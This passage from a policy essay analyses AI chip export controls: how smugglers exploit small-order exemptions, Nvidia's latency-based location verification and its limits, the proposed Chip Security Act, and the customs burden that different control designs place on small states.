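That limit would have spared universities and hospitals a lot of paperwork, but it was high enough for smugglers to exploit. At eight chips each, the 917 servers in the Aperia case would hold

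917 × 8 = 7,336 chips,

and five companies could have ordered that many under the exception, since 7,336 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 4.3. The exception did not allow anyone to send the chips on to China, but it removed the licence application in which BIS might have noticed something odd about the buyers.

Nuclear buyers had used the same trick. Fitzpatrick reports that Iraq often split an order so that each part stayed below the quantity that triggered export controls, and that Hempel frequently sent heavy water in consignments just under the 1,000 kilograms at which he would have had to notify the authorities.

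A lower limit would make splitting much harder. With a limit of 100 chips, a smuggler would need 74 front companies to obtain the same 7,336, while a university could still buy a dozen servers freely. BIS would also have to add up orders by companies with the same owner, so it would still have to find out who owns them.

Nobody knows how well the rule would have worked. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally withdraw the rule, along with the country tiers and the exception for small orders, until 19 November 2026. A small state that had hired officers and written regulations to suit the rule would have wasted much of the effort.

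Under its replacement, by contrast, most countries that needed no licence before still need none, but BIS has picked out five, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because it thinks they present an unacceptable risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

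This is a sensible way to avoid burdening countries that smugglers do not use, but it is slow. BIS needs evidence of diversion before it can justify adding a country, and by then the chips may be gone. The Bangkok allegations became public six months before Thailand went on the list. India is not one of the five, although C4ADS found chips passing through it to China.

### Checking where a chip is

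If suppliers could reliably tell where their chips were, a host country's customs service would matter less. Nvidia has a tool for this, Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a program on its servers that reports on the chips to an online service run by Nvidia. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) explains that the time a message takes to travel between a chip and Nvidia's servers gives an estimate of which country the chip is in.

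The method relies on a physical limit. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a computer in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a question and gets the answer back in five thousandths of a second, the chip can be no further away than

200,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres.

The time is divided by two because the signal has to go out and come back. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometres from southern China, so an answer from a chip in southern China would take at least 25 thousandths of a second. Slow equipment or an indirect cable can make a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer if the answer really comes from that chip.

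The test could not distinguish Malaysia from Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur and Singapore are only about 300 kilometres apart. It would also be difficult to use near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so the measurement there would have to be accurate to within about two milliseconds.

A smuggler could try to have a computer in Malaysia answer on behalf of a chip in China. To prevent this, the chip needs to sign its answers with a secret key that nobody can copy. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses cryptographic checks to confirm that components are genuine, but only for Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100 and H200 belong to the older Hopper generation.

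These checks would have made the fake servers in the Super Micro case much less useful, because a broken machine cannot sign a message. The real servers in China would have responded too slowly or not at all.

An offline chip is harder to interpret, though, because it may be waiting for installation, need repairs or have been moved to China. Someone still has to visit the building to find out which.

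By early November 2026, Nvidia was requiring new cloud partners in Southeast Asia to use the tool. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, outside the United States. The tool then covered more than 100,000 chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported about 136,000. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse to comply.

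The requirement also does not cover companies that buy servers only to resell them. Such a company is not a neocloud and may never switch the servers on.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require something similar by law. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act by 42 votes to none in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which both chambers still had to pass.

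That choice leaves much to the department's discretion. The committee's version did not require companies to include tracking technology or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The committee's version also accepted some existing business practices as security measures and let the commerce secretary waive parts of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

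In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version she discusses allowed "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced, and gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. She says she has no legal experience, but her worry about audits is well founded, because advance notice allegedly let the brokers in the Super Micro case set up dummy servers.

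In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

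Other evidence supports Foster's position. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The Center for AI Safety, which is campaigning for the bill, says that working prototypes exist on the H100. Alphabet, however, controls the buildings its chips are in and has no reason to evade its own tracking. Tracking a dishonest customer's chips is harder, but Nvidia's move in November suggests it considers the method at least good enough to use.

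Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. That would make stolen or diverted chips much less valuable, but it would also let the United States, or Nvidia, disable a foreign country's data centres, which few governments would accept willingly.

### Comparing the designs

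A government choosing between these approaches has at least four options, which it can combine.

| Design | Against the Khan network | Against chip smuggling | Burden on a small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt states with no industry | Would have exempted ten of the 13 states | Would exempt nearly every possible hub | None |
| Exempt small volumes | Weak, because buyers split their orders | Reasonable if the limit is low and suppliers can identify owners | Light |
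| Minimum duty on transit, brokering and company records | Could have linked SCOPE's parts to Libya through papers in Dubai | Lets officials act on tips and trace the buyers | Moderate |
| Supplier-side checks | Impractical with so many small workshops | Good at finding chips that have moved, poor at identifying renters | Light |

An exemption for states without a chip industry is the hardest kind to defend, even though it is the easiest to administer. A smuggler needs a host country's airport, company register or electricity supply, and a state can have all of these without a chip factory.

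Under a minimum duty, the state would need a law that lets officers hold and open goods in transit, including in free zones, when they have a credible warning. Traders and brokers would have to keep records of what they bought, who received it and where it went next. The company register would have to record who really owns each firm, and one office would have to answer foreign requests for information. The state would not need a licensing office or a long control list.

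These rules would not stop a broker who lied consistently, but investigators could find the lie afterwards. Checks by suppliers can fill some of the remaining gaps. If Nvidia lost contact with a group of chips in a small country, it could ask the authorities there to visit the site, and they would have the power to do so.

### The burden on a small customs service

There are no good figures for what a minimum duty would cost, but the Emirati port that picked out five to ten of its roughly 1,000 daily shipments for a closer look gives some idea of scale. If each of ten inspections took two officers two hours, which is only a guess, the daily total would be

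10 × 2 × 2 = 40 hours,

or the work of five officers on eight-hour shifts. A port with a tenth of the traffic would need half an officer's time. Most small customs services could manage that, as long as they inspected only suspicious cargo.

For a small state, a lack of expertise is a bigger problem than a lack of staff time. An officer can learn to recognise a server in an afternoon, but even a much larger agency can fail to trace the server's buyer through a chain of holding companies. Fulcrum adds that these structures often change through mergers and reorganisations, which makes tracing harder. A small state would do better to collect the names and documents and leave the tracing to the supplier's government.

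Inspecting chips also takes customs officers away from other work. Many poor countries rely on customs duties for much of their revenue, and officers can't collect duties while they are opening crates for the United States. Catching a diverted server mostly benefits the country that wanted to keep it out of China. It is therefore fair to expect the United States to pay for training and equipment and to send advance notice of large chip shipments, much as a Dubai police official once proposed for dual-use goods.

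Some of the cost is unavoidable because Resolution 1540 already obliges every state to control nuclear-related goods in transit. A customs service that can hold a suspicious crate of centrifuge parts can use the same officers and warehouse for a crate of servers. It would also need a legal power that covers chips, a short guide to recognising them and a contact at BIS.
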